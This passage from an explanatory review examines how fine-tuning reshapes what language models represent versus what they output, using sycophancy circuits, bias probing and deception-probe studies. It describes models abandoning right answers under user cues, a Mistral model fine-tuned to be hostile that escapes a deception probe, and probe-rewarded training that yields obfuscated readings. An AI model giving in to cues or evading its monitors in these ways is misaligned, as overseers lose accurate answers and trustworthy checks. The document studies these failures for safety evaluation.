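| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chats. The signs of AI writing in news don't carry over to private messages, and some indicate the opposite there. A probe fitted on news in the original base model also ranked the chats backwards. Across individual chats, its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels had apparently taught the models to use a signal the base model already had, even where it was misleading.

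This could happen to the firm's adviser. Suppose the developer retrains it on steelmakers, where large stocks of unsold goods usually precede a default. If large stocks are a sign of health among foundries, the retrained adviser might rank foundries backwards while still representing their risk correctly internally. The developer would need to test the retrained adviser on industries outside its training examples.

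Fine-tuning hardly affected what refitted probes could read. Their sensitivity was 2.93 to 3.14 on the newspaper segments, compared with 3.14 in the base model, and 1.32 to 1.45 on the chats, compared with 1.42. Probes transferred between versions of the model with almost no loss at the tokens of the text. But at the last token, transferring a probe on the newspaper segments lowered its sensitivity by 2.09 after training with correct labels and by 0.86 after training with random ones. Training with random labels had barely changed the model's answers, so an old probe can fail even when the answers stay nearly the same.

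The study used one base model, and training without the added examples did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The study shows that a few examples can determine how a model uses the information it represents, but it does not identify which examples in the official fine-tuning caused the decline.

### Training that strengthens the pull of a cue

An adviser could keep an accurate estimate and still become easier to sway. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five base models with their post-trained versions. It uses seven kinds of cue that point to a wrong answer without giving evidence for it, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is C".

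Four of the five base models, all but Qwen 2.5, abandoned right answers for the cued option at most 4% as often as the assistants did. The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations that separated cases where an assistant gave in from cases where it resisted. In the assistants, such directions had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.82. In the same four base models, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUROC beyond what the question alone could predict. The researchers concluded that alignment tuning makes the signal three to five times stronger, but they did not adjust the assistants' figure for the question in the same way.

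A study published in July used OLMo 2's intermediate versions to find when the change happened. The share of right answers that the model abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning. The directions found after that stage were already similar to those in the final model. These results seemed to show that post-training mostly creates the weakness.

Three of the same researchers revised that conclusion in October in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They found that a base model's low rate of giving in can result from the prompt's format. In an assistant's chat format, four of six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to change. In plain text, base models often gave in. On matched questions, post-training significantly reduced the rate of giving in for four of the six families, but increased it for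 OLMo 2 from 33% to 43%.

They traced the behaviour to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into a token's activations. In three models, resetting eight of these heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to a wrong answer, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The base models already had these heads. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it give in to the cue in chat format as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

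Later training made the pull stronger. The cue's effect grew in 12 of 13 tests between the version trained on preferences and the version after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Exchanging the attention patterns of six middle layers between those two versions moved each one 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's level of susceptibility. The October results therefore support part of the July conclusion. Post-training can activate and strengthen cue-following, but it uses components that already exist.

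These findings are compatible with truth directions surviving post-training, because a model could represent the right answer and still follow the cue. But both studies recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether the model still represented the right answer when it followed the cue. Retraining an adviser to ignore commissions might make it more responsive to a manager's opinion, even if the training didn't involve managers' opinions, so the developer should repeat the swapped-stakes test with other cues.

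Reducing the influence of cues can also make a model less accurate when the cues are right. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the wrong answers the suggestion had caused. When the suggestion was right, the same change removed 76% of the accuracy the suggestion had added. An adviser loses nothing by ignoring who earns a commission, but if it ignored the manager, it could miss a correct warning about the supplier.

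### Evidence from social bias

Researchers studying gender and racial bias had already encountered the difference between outputs and internal states. Older language systems represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, and these vectors reproduced gender stereotypes. Several groups developed ways to remove the bias, but in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that such methods were superficial and left biased information in the vectors (recounted in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*).

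Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found something similar in BERT and RoBERTa, models that turn text into activations for uses such as search. They measured how easily a probe could recover a person's gender from the activations for a short biography. One debiasing method, which randomly switches off more of the model during extra training, slightly improved BERT-base's results on all three bias benchmarks. But it also made gender easier to recover, raising the score from 23.5 to 24.6. Training BERT-large from the start on text with the gendered words replaced made gender much harder to recover, lowering the score from 23.1 to 12.0. Using the same kind of data only after pretraining lowered it to 20.3.

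They treat recoverable gender as a bias in itself, which is debatable, since a model has to distinguish "he" from "she" to understand a biography. Someone who wants a model to disregard gender may be disappointed that gender information can still be recovered after training, but the firm wants the adviser's estimate of default risk to remain recoverable.

Alignment can also remove a useful representation. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% after. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it made biased pairings 64.1% of the time before and 91.4% after. Random pairing would give 50%.

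To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. The base model's activations favoured neither reading by much, but the aligned model's favoured colour. The researchers suggest that the aligned model didn't represent the task as being about race, so its training against racial bias had no effect. Replacing the activations with ones taken from an explicit mention of race lowered the aligned model's rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

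A model that takes "black" to mean a colour may be showing an association with darkness rather than a racial stereotype. The bias did largely disappear in the 70B model when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, with 38.5% biased pairings. Even so, the direct question was misleading about what alignment had done. An adviser trained to deny that commissions affect it might likewise pass every direct question and still rank the sponsored supplier first, especially if it had become worse at recognising a conflict of interest. The developer should therefore include test tasks that never mention bias.

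### When the estimate itself moves

Training that changes the estimate to match the recommendation would produce the "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues predicted. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) looked for a similar effect by comparing a model that supposedly represented its conduct internally as harmful with one trained to treat the same conduct as justified.

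Both models were versions of Mistral 7B that responded with hostility to questions about losing weight, the first 97% of the time and the second 95%. They were rarely or never hostile otherwise. A probe for deceptive intent, applied to layers 16 to 21 before the model started to answer, flagged the first model 96% of the time, the second 21%, and the unmodified model 33%. By this measure, the second model looked no more deceptive than the unmodified one. Another probe, applied just before the hostile reply, flagged the first model every time and never flagged the second.

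Haralambiev concludes that the second model escaped detection because it had come to believe that its hostility was helpful. A control experiment makes this less certain. Both models processed a hostile reply written in advance, with a similar justification supplied for the second model, and the probe flagged both every time. If the second model had changed its view, a justification in someone else's words would probably still have helped it escape detection at least some of the time. The probe may have been responding to the words that the second model tended to write.

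The second model scored about 10 on a scale where 0 was the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, which suggests that the probe was working far outside the range of its training data. In earlier layers, the intent probe flagged even the unmodified model 83% of the time. Haralambiev proved that no efficient detector can work when a model's harmful behaviour is triggered by a rule as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof does not explain this result, because a question about weight loss is easy to recognise and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such rules.

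The experiment shows that a probe for deception can miss harmful conduct in one model that it catches in another. A developer whose probe finds no deception should therefore still compare the original and retrained advisers' estimates for past suppliers. If the original adviser's estimates were more accurate for the suppliers it favoured, the retraining probably distorted the retrained adviser's estimates.

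A developer might also use the probe in training, by rewarding the model according to the probe's reading. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that this has produced honesty in some conditions and an unreliable reading in others. Any developer who tries it should keep separate probes and test questions out of the training, so they can still check the adviser independently.
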